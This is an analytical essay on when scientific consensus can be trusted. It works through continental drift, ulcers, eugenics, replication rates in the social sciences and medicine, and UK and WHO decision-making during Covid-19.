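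Vickers advises laypeople to judge whether a claim has passed 95 per cent agreement by checking whether specialists still debate it at their conferences. This is sensible, though specialists may also have stopped debating a claim because nobody has thought of an alternative. A poll won't always settle the matter either, since even the claim that a virus causes Covid-19 fell just short of 95 per cent in his own network's survey. Non-experts can recognise near-unanimity without being able to tell 94 per cent agreement from 96.

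Vickers also argues that scientists gain so much from criticising one another that 95 per cent of them would hardly ever agree without excellent evidence. But he accepts that they sometimes follow the crowd, and Alai says that Vickers's case ultimately rests on the historical record. The rule is therefore an induction from history too. Vickers lists 30 claims and bodies of knowledge that met it long ago, but he chose them as clear examples of lasting knowledge, so they aren't a random sample. Even if they were, and none had failed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10 per cent (3 ÷ 30). The rule is a good guide to which claims are very safe, but it can't guarantee any of them.

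### Continental drift

In the early twentieth century, most geologists thought the continents had always been roughly where they are now. Many explained the matching fossils of Africa and South America by land bridges that had since sunk. In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed instead that the continents had once formed a single landmass and drifted apart. He pointed out that their coastlines fitted together, that rock formations on one side of the Atlantic continued on the other, and that glaciers had left traces in places that are now hot, such as India.

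Wegener couldn't explain what moved the continents. He suggested forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides, but the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these were far too weak. Wegener also believed that Greenland was moving away from Europe by several metres a year, when the real figure is about two centimetres. Geologists therefore had good reasons for doubt, but some were also contemptuous. At a symposium in New York in 1926, the geologist Rollin Chamberlin repeated a colleague's remark that accepting continental drift would mean forgetting everything geologists had learned in the previous 70 years.

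Opposition to continental drift was strongest in the United States. In South Africa, Alexander du Toit collected further evidence for drift. In Britain, Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents in the hot rock beneath the continents could carry them, and included the idea in a popular textbook in 1944. Vickers argues that the belief in fixed continents met neither of his conditions, and he is probably right. But an American student who asked her professors in 1940 would have found that nearly all of them rejected drift.

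New evidence began to arrive in the 1950s. Many rocks preserve the direction the Earth's magnetic field had when they formed. British researchers found that old rocks in Europe and North America pointed to different positions for the north pole, and that the difference largely disappeared if they assumed the Atlantic had once been closed. In the early 1960s the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans and spreads outwards.

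In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, at Cambridge, saw how to test whether the sea floor spreads. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so spreading sea floor should have stripes of alternating magnetism that match on either side of a ridge. A Canadian, Lawrence Morley, had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his paper. A survey of a South Pacific ridge, published in 1966, showed an almost perfectly symmetrical pattern. Most specialists changed their minds within a few years.

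Geologists took more than 50 years after Wegener's proposal to accept that continents move, but only a few years after the decisive data appeared. The theory they accepted also differed from his. Wegener pictured continents ploughing through the ocean floor, whereas in the modern theory the continents and the floor move together as parts of large plates. Laudan cites this as a case where a theory about real things was still unsuccessful for some 30 years, until geologists had greatly modified it.

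Harker worried that if geology had been somewhat more diverse and united in this case, it might have met Vickers's conditions while being wrong. Vickers replies that this has never happened. That is true on his reading of history, but the rule's perfect record may be partly due to luck.

### Stomach ulcers

By 1980 doctors had long regarded ulcers as a disease of excess stomach acid, made worse by stress and smoking. They had some good evidence for this, since acid-reducing drugs introduced in the 1970s healed most ulcers within weeks, although the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs. Doctors were less sure why some people got ulcers, but most were confident that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer had examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, probably because he used a stain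 that shows stomach bacteria poorly.

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in samples from inflamed stomachs. Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor, joined him in 1981. They studied 100 patients and found the bacteria in all 13 who had ulcers in the duodenum, just below the stomach. They tried for months to grow the bacteria and succeeded in 1982, after accidentally leaving some dishes in the incubator over the Easter weekend.

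Critics could reasonably reply that bacteria might settle in tissue that an ulcer had already damaged. Marshall's experiment on himself gave him an inflamed stomach but no ulcer, so it answered only part of the objection. Treatment trials were much more persuasive. In a 1988 trial that Marshall and Warren ran with colleagues, healed ulcers returned within a year in 84 per cent of patients who still had the bacteria and 21 per cent of those who no longer did. In an American trial published in 1992, duodenal ulcers returned in 95 per cent of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug and 12 per cent of those who also took antibacterial drugs. In 1994, 12 years after Marshall and Warren first grew the bacteria, a US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics.

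The establishment did not silence Marshall, though people often tell this as the story of a heroic outsider who was silenced. Many specialists were dismissive, and in 1983 an Australian gastroenterology society rejected his paper for its annual meeting, though it accepted most of the others. But The Lancet published the two men's letters the same year and their full paper in 1984. Other laboratories soon found the bacteria too, and researchers in several countries began trials.

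Whether the old consensus met Vickers's rule depends on how the claim is worded. In 1980 nearly all specialists would have agreed, correctly, that acid contributes to ulcers. They might also have agreed that bacteria do not cause ulcers. Vickers could reply that few would have called this an established fact, because hardly anyone had studied it recently. That may be true, but nobody surveyed specialists at the time. This case is harder for the rule than continental drift because gastroenterology was already a large, international field.

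### Eugenics

Francis Galton, an English scientist, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human population by selective breeding. By the 1910s many biologists and doctors believed that "feeble-mindedness" was hereditary, and some Americans attributed it to a single gene. Officials applied the label to people with low test scores and to many who were merely poor or had children outside marriage. Eugenicists concluded that the state should stop such people from having children, and Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907.

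In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law by eight votes to one. The state then sterilised Carrie Buck, whom officials had labelled feeble-minded after she became pregnant at 17. Her school record had been normal, and she later said that she had been raped. Germany passed its own law in 1933, based partly on American models, and sterilised about 400,000 people.

Scientists had some of the evidence against eugenics early on. Suppose that feeble-mindedness really did come from a single gene, and that the 1 per cent of people with two copies of it had the condition. About 18 per cent of the population would then be healthy carriers with one copy each, and they would have nine-tenths of all the copies. If the state sterilised everyone with the condition in every generation, the gene's share would fall according to the formula

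share after n generations = starting share ÷ (1 + n × starting share).

The starting share is 10 per cent, so reducing the condition from 1 person in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would take about 22 generations, or more than 500 years. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published calculations of this kind in 1917. In 1913, David Heron, in London, had already attacked the American family studies as careless.

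Eugenics probably didn't meet Vickers's conditions. Specialists disagreed about how people inherited feeble-mindedness, and the researchers seldom included anyone from the groups they wanted to sterilise. The conclusion that the state should sterilise people was also a moral and political one, so it wouldn't have been a scientific fact however many scientists agreed with it.

However, someone in 1925 would have found the rule very hard to apply. Most American school biology textbooks of the period recommended eugenics, and many universities taught it. In 1921, New York's natural history museum had hosted an international eugenics congress. Thomas Hunt Morgan, the leading American geneticist, had left a eugenics committee in 1915 because of its reckless claims. But for years he did not criticise the movement publicly, which made the experts appear more united than they were.

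The geologists' mistake did little harm to anyone except a few colleagues, but Carrie Buck's sterilization was permanent. Someone can reasonably accept a claim as probably true and still demand much stronger evidence before the government uses it to justify an irreversible act.

### What past mistakes can show

These three cases show that eminent scientists can agree widely on something false, or use weak science to support something cruel. Historians write about them because they are striking, so they can't tell us how often this happens. Hardly anyone writes about a consensus that formed in 1900 and is still correct. To estimate a rate, someone would have to take a random sample of claims that scientists agreed on at some date, perhaps from the textbooks of 1950, and count how many have since been overturned. The rate would probably be much higher for explanations than for observations,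 and higher in some fields than in others.

Even if settled science were often overturned, that would not make any particular dissenter likely to be right. Suppose that one consensus in twenty is wrong, and that ten dissenters each propose a different replacement for the same one. Even if one of them is sure to be right whenever the consensus is wrong, each has on average only a one in 200 chance of being right. The Australian geologist Samuel Warren Carey, for example, was an early supporter of continental drift and was right to reject the old consensus that the continents were fixed. But he came to believe, wrongly, that they had separated because the Earth was expanding.

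Experts changed their minds about ulcers because trials showed that killing the bacteria stopped most ulcers from coming back. Opponents of vaccines sometimes compare themselves to Marshall because experts reject their claims too, but a dissenter needs similar results to deserve the comparison.

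## How often published findings hold up when repeated

Nobody knows how often settled science turns out to be wrong, but scientists can estimate a failure rate for single published findings by sampling papers and testing their claims again with new or independent data. This is called replication. In the social sciences, where researchers have done the most replication, about half of the attempts fail.

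### Why a positive result may be false

Most fields call a result "statistically significant" if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 per cent of the time. It is easy to conclude that only 5 per cent of significant results are false. But the share also depends on how many of the tested ideas were true to begin with, as the epidemiologist John Ioannidis (2005) explained in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. His formula is

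share of positive results that are true = (power × R) ÷ (power × R + α),

where R is the number of true hypotheses tested for every false one, α is the chance that a test of a false hypothesis comes out positive (usually 0.05), and power is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. Small studies have low power.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true, so that R is 0.25. The 800 false ones will produce about 40 positive results by chance. If power is 80 per cent, the 200 true ones will produce 160, and 80 per cent of all the positive results will be true. If power is only 20 per cent, the true ones will produce 40, and only half of the positive results will be true. The share falls because the weaker studies find fewer real effects but produce the same number of false positives.

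Researchers can also turn a negative result into a positive one, for instance by trying several outcomes and reporting the one that worked. Ioannidis used the letter u for the share of would-be negative results that end up as positive ones in this way. With R still at 0.25, his fuller formula gives these shares of true positive results:

| | No bias | u = 0.1 | u = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power 80% | 80% | 59% | 39% |
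| Power 20% | 50% | 33% | 25% |

Unpublished results also distort the evidence. Drug companies must register trials with the US Food and Drug Administration in advance if they want to use them to get a drug approved, so outsiders can compare the agency's records with the journals. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* compares them for 105 trials of antidepressants. The agency considered 53 of the trials positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published all but one of the positive trials but only 25 of the others, and ten of those were reported as positive because their authors left out unfavourable outcomes or changed the main outcome. A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 62 apparent successes out of 77, or 81 per cent, when the real figure was about half. Antidepressants may still work, since a trial can miss a real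 effect, but the evidence was much less consistent than it would have seemed to the doctor.

### Are most published findings false?

Ioannidis wrote that it "can be proven" that most published research findings are false, but the result of his formula depends on the values supplied for R, power and bias. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, called the proof partly circular. In Ioannidis's worked examples, the only kinds of study with at least a 50 per cent chance of being right were those whose hypotheses he had assumed were at least 50 per cent likely beforehand. Goodman and Greenland also objected that he gave an overwhelming result the same weight as one that barely reached significance, and that even a small bias term made it impossible for any study to be convincing.

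In his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland* (2007), Ioannidis said that his equations work with any significance threshold. He accepted that bias sets a ceiling, and gave a formula for it that simplifies to R ÷ (R + u). If R is 0.25 and u is 0.1, the ceiling is 71 per cent, however large the study. He saw this as a reason to reduce bias, not a flaw in the model. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the sizes of u and R, which the equations can't determine.

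Others have tried to estimate the share of false findings from published results. Jager and Leek (2013), in *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true*, searched the abstracts of 77,430 papers in five leading medical journals and concluded that 14 per cent of the positive results were false. After critics found faults in the method, Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, corrected several of them and looked only at clinical trials. They estimated the largest share of positive results that could be false. Suppose 30 of 100 tests come out positive and all 70 negative results come from false hypotheses. Tests of false hypotheses come out negative 95 per cent of the time, so about 74 of the hypotheses would be false, and at most about 4 of the 30 positive results would be false. Their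 final estimate was 13 per cent, with a range of 8 to 21.

"False" here means the treatment has no effect, so a drug with a real but useless effect counts as a true finding. Schimmack and Bartoš also found clear signs that journals published exaggerated effects.

Their estimate doesn't contradict Ioannidis as much as the titles suggest. He thought that a positive result from a large, well-run trial would be right about 85 per cent of the time, and that exploratory studies would do far worse. Early research on genes and disease supports him. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, cite a survey of 166 reported links that had each been studied at least three times. Only six had replicated consistently. Most published findings are probably false in some kinds of research, but nobody has shown that this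 is true of published research as a whole.

### The SCORE project

In 2015 a large group of psychologists reported that they had repeated 100 studies from their field. According to *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects*, 97 per cent of the original studies had found a significant effect, but only 36 per cent of the replications found one in the same direction. A project in experimental economics had a higher replication rate, 61 per cent, but covered only 18 studies.

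SCORE, a project funded by the US military research agency DARPA, was much broader. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) retested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields from economics to education. All the claims were positive results. Research teams used the original materials where they could, and had their plans reviewed before they started. The project drew the papers at random, but could repeat only those for which it found willing researchers and enough money.

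With each paper counted equally, 49.3 per cent replicated, meaning that the new study found a significant effect with the same pattern. About 40 per cent showed no significant effect when repeated, and about 10 per cent showed a significant effect with an opposing pattern. Rates ranged from 42.5 per cent in economics to 63.1 per cent in education, but there were only 13 education papers, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

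The effects also shrank. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 means two things are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that the other accounts for, so the typical finding went from explaining about 6 per cent of the variation to explaining 1 per cent. An effect that small can be too weak to justify a policy even if the finding replicates.

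Tyner and colleagues measured replication success in thirteen ways, which gave success rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. The highest rate came from pooling the old data with the new, so the original result counted towards its own confirmation. The lowest came from checking whether the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error. By that measure, a replication that finds a clear effect still fails if the effect is much smaller than the first study reported.

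A failed replication doesn't prove the original claim was false. The typical replication was almost certain to detect an effect as large as the published one, but published effects tend to be too large. A simple study with 545 participants, the median in the project, would nearly always detect a correlation of 0.25 but would miss one of 0.10 about a third of the time. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to reach a conclusion. Combining the two, with a method that allows for the original having been selected for its positive result, ruled out "no effect" in 73 per cent of 225 pairs. Many of the failed replications may therefore have tested real effects that the original study exaggerated, though the 73 per cent still relies partly on the original data.

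Other SCORE researchers checked whether repeating a paper's original analysis on the same data gave the same results. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers, but their authors supplied it for only 144. The team reanalysed 143 papers, some with data they had to reconstruct, and got exactly the published numbers for 53.6 per cent and at least roughly the same numbers for 73.5 per cent. When they had both the data and the computer code, they got at least roughly the same numbers for 91 per cent, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Poor record-keeping probably explains more of the failures than errors in the published numbers do.

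Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, gave the data from each of 100 studies to at least five analysts, who chose their own methods. About 74 per cent of the 504 reanalyses reached the original conclusion, and 2 per cent reached the opposite one. But all the analysts supported the original claim for only 34 of the 100 studies. A published paper usually reports one of many reasonable analyses, so readers can't tell whether another careful researcher would have called the result inconclusive.

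### Predicting what will replicate

Zimmer (2026) reported in The New York Times that DARPA had wanted a quick way to rate papers, something like a credit score. People turned out to be fairly good at predicting which findings would replicate. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares two sets of forecasts with the results of 37 replications. Traders betting on the outcomes were right 73 per cent of the time, and groups that discussed each paper were right 68 per cent.

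Prediction markets can overestimate how many findings will replicate. Dreber (2026) describes one in which traders expected 70 per cent of 28 studies to replicate, but only 57 per cent did.

Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the project's three AI systems could not predict which claims would replicate. Newer programs have done better in a competition that began in 2025. In the last round, 61 per cent of the claims they rated highest replicated, compared with 29 per cent of those they rated lowest, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. Such ratings would help a reader decide which papers to doubt first, but they can't replace repeating the study.

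### Laboratory biology and medical practice

Biologists have also had trouble repeating published findings. In 2012 a former head of cancer research at the drug company Amgen reported that its scientists had confirmed only 6 of 53 landmark findings from preclinical research, which uses cells and animals. He didn't name the papers, so outsiders couldn't check. A public project that finished in 2021 planned to repeat 193 cancer experiments but completed only 50, partly because the original papers didn't describe their methods fully enough. Zimmer says fewer than half of the results held up.

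Those projects chose prominent papers, but the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which reported in 2025, sampled ordinary biomedical research from Brazil. More than 50 laboratories repeated experiments that used common methods, and reviewers judged the attempts valid for 47 experiments. Between 15 and 45 per cent of these replicated, depending on which of five criteria the researchers applied.

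Few laboratory findings ever affect patients, so it is more worrying when a good trial shows that a treatment doctors already use doesn't work, or works no better than what it replaced. The physician Vinay Prasad calls this a medical reversal. In 2002, for example, surgeons in Houston compared a common keyhole operation for arthritic knees with a sham operation in which they only cut the skin. Many surgeons had believed in the operation because their patients felt better afterwards, but the patients who had the sham did equally well.

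In a 2013 paper, Prasad and colleagues read 2,044 articles from ten years of the New England Journal of Medicine and found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 contradicted the practice (a "reversal"), 138 supported it and 79 were inconclusive. In 2019 Diana Herrera-Perez, Prasad and others found 396 reversals in about 3,000 randomised trials from three leading journals.

The first study gives a rate of 40 per cent (146 ÷ 363) and the second about 13 per cent. The second rate is lower because its denominator includes trials of new treatments, which can't produce a reversal, not because medicine had become more reliable. Neither figure is the failure rate of medicine as a whole, because researchers tend to test practices that somebody already doubts, rather than ones like setting broken legs. The reversals show that doctors' agreement about a treatment is much weaker evidence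 if nobody has compared the treatment with an alternative.

### One paper and a body of evidence

The replication rates from SCORE and the laboratory projects are for single papers, while a well-supported consensus rests on many. So even if half of published findings fail, that alone isn't a reason to disbelieve scientists about vaccines or the climate. People who reject a particular consensus often argue that it is, citing the "reproducibility crisis", which Trump's 2025 order on "gold standard science" also cited.

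Repeated positive results quickly raise the odds that a claim is true. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, points out that without bias, Ioannidis's formula amounts to multiplying R, the odds before the study that the claim is true, by power ÷ α. With 80 per cent power and an α of 0.05, each positive result multiplies the odds by 16. If one hypothesis is true for every ten that are false, a single positive study makes a claim 62 per cent likely to be true. A second independent one raises that to 96 per cent, and a third to 99.8 per cent.

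That calculation assumes that no other studies failed. Moonesinghe and colleagues calculated how likely a claim is to be true when ten teams test it. With the same starting odds and power, the likelihood is only about 20 per cent if we know only that at least one team got a positive result, but 90 per cent if at least three did. Someone who cites one striking paper and ignores the other nine has therefore shown very little. People do this when they cite Andrew Wakefield's paper on the MMR vaccine against the large studies that came later.

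Moonesinghe and colleagues left bias out of their calculation and warned that it could undo the benefit of replication. If every team has the same bias, as in the diet soda studies, a third positive result adds little evidence to the first.

### Ego depletion

Psychologists' research on willpower produced a large body of evidence that turned out to be weak. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and three colleagues sat hungry students in front of freshly baked chocolate cookies and told some of them to eat only radishes. The radish eaters then gave up on an impossible puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those who had eaten chocolate kept trying for about 19. Baumeister concluded that self-control draws on a limited supply of energy, and called its exhaustion "ego depletion".

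The idea soon appeared in textbooks and a bestselling book. A 2010 review combined 198 tests and found a fairly large average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which means the average "depleted" person would do worse than about 73 per cent of people who were not depleted. Most psychologists would probably have called the effect well established, though nobody polled them.

Other researchers then noticed that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, as you would expect if small studies were published only when they found something. After correcting for this, they thought the true effect might be close to zero. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested more than 2,000 people with a single procedure they had fixed in advance, and found an effect of 0.04. Baumeister objected that the procedure, a tedious computer task, didn't really use up self-control. That was a reasonable complaint, but in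 2021 a second project, led by his long-time collaborator Kathleen Vohs, used two procedures that experts had helped to choose. With 36 laboratories and about 3,500 people, it found an effect of 0.06.

Some psychologists, including Baumeister, still believe in ego depletion, and a small effect may exist under some conditions. But the 198 tests were much weaker evidence than one might expect from so many. Nearly all used the same design, in which people did one tiring task and then another. Most were small, and nobody knows how many negative results went unpublished. Models of how false claims come to be accepted as facts predict this kind of literature.

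The evidence on vaccines and autism is different, because it includes very large studies and draws on more than one method. Journals also prefer positive results, so publication bias would have worked against a finding of no link, and a researcher who found a convincing link would have received a great deal of attention.

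## "Following the science" in the Covid-19 pandemic

When Covid-19 reached Britain in January 2020, scientists had known about the virus for only a few weeks, so they had no large body of repeated studies to rely on. Ministers still told the public that they were "following the science". They used some version of the phrase at 15 of the 30 press conferences they held between 17 March and 17 April, according to Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*. In that report, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, examines how the country's four governments made their main decisions.

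### The inquiry's verdict on the phrase

Hallett concluded that ministers should not have used the phrase as a mantra to justify their policies. She objected mainly that it blurred the line between scientists' advice and ministers' decisions. Ministers also had to consider jobs, schools and what the police could enforce, but anyone who heard only the phrase might have thought scientists had chosen the policy. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that people had wanted to "slightly hide behind" the science. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, said he had seen the limits of the phrase by 28 February 2020, because only elected politicians could settle the moral dilemmas, but his government kept using it. Hallett thought the confusion might have contributed to the abuse scientists received from some members of the public.

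She also objected that the phrase implied a single, fixed scientific view, which made later policy changes hard to understand. Nor did the phrase make clear which science ministers were following. Their main source was the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel the government convenes in a crisis. The government did not publish SAGE's minutes until 29 May 2020, two months after the first lockdown began. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival panel called Independent SAGE in response to the secrecy.

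Some who used the phrase defended it. Jason Leitch, a senior health adviser in Scotland, told the inquiry that it was simply true. The phrase was accurate for the lockdown of 23 March, which all four governments had received clear advice to impose. But on 4 July the UK government lifted most restrictions in England after advisers had warned that this was high-risk, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. In August the government paid half the cost of restaurant meals to help the industry. Vallance said he did not know about that scheme until the day the government announced it, the BBC reported. There may have been good economic reasons for both decisions, but neither followed from scientific advice.

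Hallett prefers the phrase "informed by the science", though she admits it leaves out everything else ministers have to weigh. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, did better on 23 April 2020, when she told the public that the science would never be exact and that her government would have to make careful judgements.

### The advisers and their advice

SAGE met 105 times in just over two years, and more than 350 scientists contributed. Hallett judged its advice to be of high quality, but the minutes gave one agreed view, left out minority opinions, and only occasionally recorded how confident the group was. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who took part, thought this steered ministers towards too few options.

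Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, gave a good reason for presenting an agreed view. If advisers gave a prime minister several conflicting opinions, he would ask them which one to believe and end up relying on one person's judgement. Hallett accepted this, and thought reaching agreement was worth the delay of two days at most. But Van-Tam's argument doesn't justify leaving out how sure the group was, and Hallett recommended that future minutes include this and explain the main uncertainties. Climate scientists on the IPCC already report their confidence and explain the main uncertainties.

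The advisers were also less independent of one another than one might expect from such a large group. Vallance admitted that organisers tended to appoint people they already knew. Leon Danon, who belonged to SAGE's modelling group, said that researchers from two London institutions dominated it. In early 2020 the leading advisers made the same serious mistake. The BBC noted that they underestimated how fast the virus was spreading, and Vallance said they had been "wrong" to think they could apply restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave over the summer.

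Ministers made this worse by not telling the advisers what the government was trying to achieve. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, said his group was slow to study lockdowns in detail because it wasn't clear that such radical measures were politically acceptable. So the advice ministers said they were following depended partly on scientists' guesses about what ministers would accept.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the lockdown should have started a week earlier, which modelling suggests would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. That number is uncertain. The Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, notes that models usually treat people's behaviour as constant until a government intervenes, and many people had begun staying at home before 23 March. The estimated effect of the lockdown may therefore include some of the effect of what people did by themselves. It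 is much harder to dispute that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths, because infections were doubling every few days.

Ministers also misunderstood what models could show. A forecast estimates what will happen, while a scenario estimates what would happen under stated conditions. In autumn 2020 the government justified a second lockdown partly with draft worst-case scenarios, one of which reached 4,000 deaths a day. Newspapers attacked the modellers when far fewer people died. The lower death toll could not show that the scenarios were wrong, because they assumed that the government would do nothing, and it had imposed a lockdown. But part of the criticism was fair, because some of the figures were already out of date when the public saw them.

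The UK Government (2026), by then led by a different party, replied in March that it "broadly agrees" with Hallett's recommendations. In the foreword, a minister accepted that the earlier government had failed to turn scientific advice into coherent policy in a transparent way. The government promised to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable in future emergencies, but reserved the right to withhold advice if sharing it might do harm, and listed public opinion as one consideration. The American geneticists could have given much the same defence for hiding their disagreements about radiation in 1956.

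### Why findings do not settle policy

In 1740 the philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morals often move from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining how. People who say that science requires a policy often do the same. "Closing the pubs will prevent 500 deaths" does not imply that the government should close them. That conclusion also needs a premise about how much preventing those deaths matters compared with the jobs and company people would lose. The premise may be so widely shared that nobody states it, but no study can supply it. One sense of "scientism" is the belief that science can supply such premises.

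Uncertainty makes another value judgement necessary. Suppose officials must decide whether to close a town's schools because of a possible outbreak. A closure that turns out to be needless costs 1 unit, and an outbreak they fail to act on costs 9. If *p* is the probability of an outbreak,

expected cost of closing = (1 − *p*) × 1

expected cost of staying open = *p* × 9.

The two costs are equal when *p* is 10 per cent, so the officials should close the schools if the probability is higher than that. More generally,

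threshold = cost of a needless closure ÷ (cost of a needless closure + cost of a missed outbreak).

If the two mistakes are equally costly, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

Suppose the epidemiologists all say that the probability of an outbreak is 30 per cent. Ruth thinks a missed outbreak would be nine times as bad as a needless closure, so she wants the schools closed. Paul thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, so he wants them open. They both believe the epidemiologists, so telling Paul to follow the science would give him no reason to change his mind. He might change it if Ruth persuaded him that he had underrated the harm of an outbreak.

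The facts still matter a great deal. If the probability were 5 per cent, Ruth and Paul would both keep the schools open, and if it were 60 per cent they would both close them. Strong evidence can therefore lead people with quite different values to agree on a policy. Waiting for better evidence also does harm, and how much depends on the facts. During a week's delay, infections slightly more than double if their doubling time is six days, and quadruple if it is three and a half.

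Ministers also need to know how much harm each mistake would do, and Hallett found that they knew very little about the economic harm. SAGE had no economic equivalent. In September 2020 Treasury officials told the chancellor that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown would be "catastrophic", but did not estimate the economic damage from letting infections rise instead. A month later Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis". Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, said there were too many unknowns to model the overall cost of a lockdown. Any estimate would indeed have been rough, but ministers had to compare the harms anyway, and without one they had to rely on instinct.

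### Value judgements inside science

Vallance's rule was that "science advisers advise and ministers decide". This is a sensible division of responsibility, but some philosophers doubt that advisers can leave every value judgement to ministers.

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so they have to decide how much is enough, and the answer should depend on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

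Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. The epidemiologists in the school example did this when they reported 30 per cent and left the threshold to Ruth and Paul. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and said that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted that the hypothesis has that probability.

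Heather Douglas gave Rudner's answer more substance in 2000 by describing the judgements scientists make before they have a probability to report. Her best example is a study of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes liver cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. Some slides were borderline. Counting these as cancer makes needless regulation more likely, while counting them as harmless makes it more likely that people will be left exposed to a poison.

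English health officials faced a similar choice when they counted Covid deaths. At first they counted anyone who died after testing positive, even if the person died of something else months later. They said they chose this rule to avoid underestimating deaths early in the pandemic. In August 2020 they began counting only people who died within 28 days of a positive test, which cut the official British total by more than 5,000. Neither rule was dishonest, but the officials had to decide whether it was worse to count too many deaths or too few.

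Douglas thinks values can help scientists decide how much evidence to demand, but can never count as evidence themselves. She also thinks scientists should declare these value judgements openly. A scientist who does so may look less neutral, and a hostile politician could use the admission against her. But if she hides the judgement, she makes a small political decision for other people without telling them. Jeffrey's advice still works for most of what a minister needs to know. When advisers can't avoid a value judgement, they can state it in a sentence and say how much their answer would change under the opposite judgement.

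### Whether the virus was airborne

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on social media: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said that the virus spread mainly in droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, which were too heavy to hang in the air. In a briefing the next day, the WHO added that an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported airborne spread. But most of the known infections were among close contacts, who can catch a virus by breathing it in.

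The claim about heavy droplets also depended on an old mistake. Many medical guidelines said that anything wider than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) would soon fall to the ground. In still air, a small droplet falls at a speed proportional to the square of its width. A 5-micrometre droplet takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres, while a 100-micrometre droplet falls roughly 400 times as fast and lands in about five seconds. So a droplet has to be around 100 micrometres wide to fall as quickly as the guidelines described.

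Physicists and engineers who study airborne particles knew this. In early April 2020, a group of 36 of them and their colleagues, led by the Australian physicist Lidia Morawska, urged the WHO to take airborne spread seriously. By then, one singer with symptoms had attended a choir practice in Washington State, and 52 of the other 60 people there had become ill. In July, Morawska and the American researcher Donald Milton published an open appeal supported by 237 other scientists.

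The WHO's advisers had reasons for doubt. Covid-19 spread much less easily than measles, the standard example of an airborne disease, and most people who lived with a patient didn't catch it. The two sides also used the word "airborne" differently. Specialists in hospital infection used it for a disease that travels long distances through the air and requires special rooms and respirators, which were scarce, while engineers meant only that people inhale the virus from the air. But members of the public who read that Covid was "NOT airborne" would have taken the word in its ordinary sense, which made the statement false.

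Three days after the appeal appeared, the WHO accepted that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. Its public advice described this kind of spread more clearly in April 2021 and used the word "airborne" that December. Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist, later said she regretted not calling the virus airborne much earlier. The British government was also slow. Its main slogan in September 2020 was "Hands, Face, Space", and it did not add "Fresh Air" until March 2021.

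There was no scientific consensus in March 2020 that the virus wasn't airborne. Many specialists in hospital infection believed it wasn't, but many of the scientists who knew most about how particles move through air did not share that view. The WHO announced the first group's view as a fact. An outsider would have found this disagreement hard to discover before July, and even the July appeal, like any petition, could not show how many experts were on each side.

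The WHO could have given useful advice without settling the dispute. Opening a window has little downside, and missing a major route of infection could kill many people, so by the threshold formula even a small probability of airborne spread justified recommending ventilation. Instead, the WHO demanded strong evidence before recommending this simple precaution but required hardly any to tell the public it was unnecessary.

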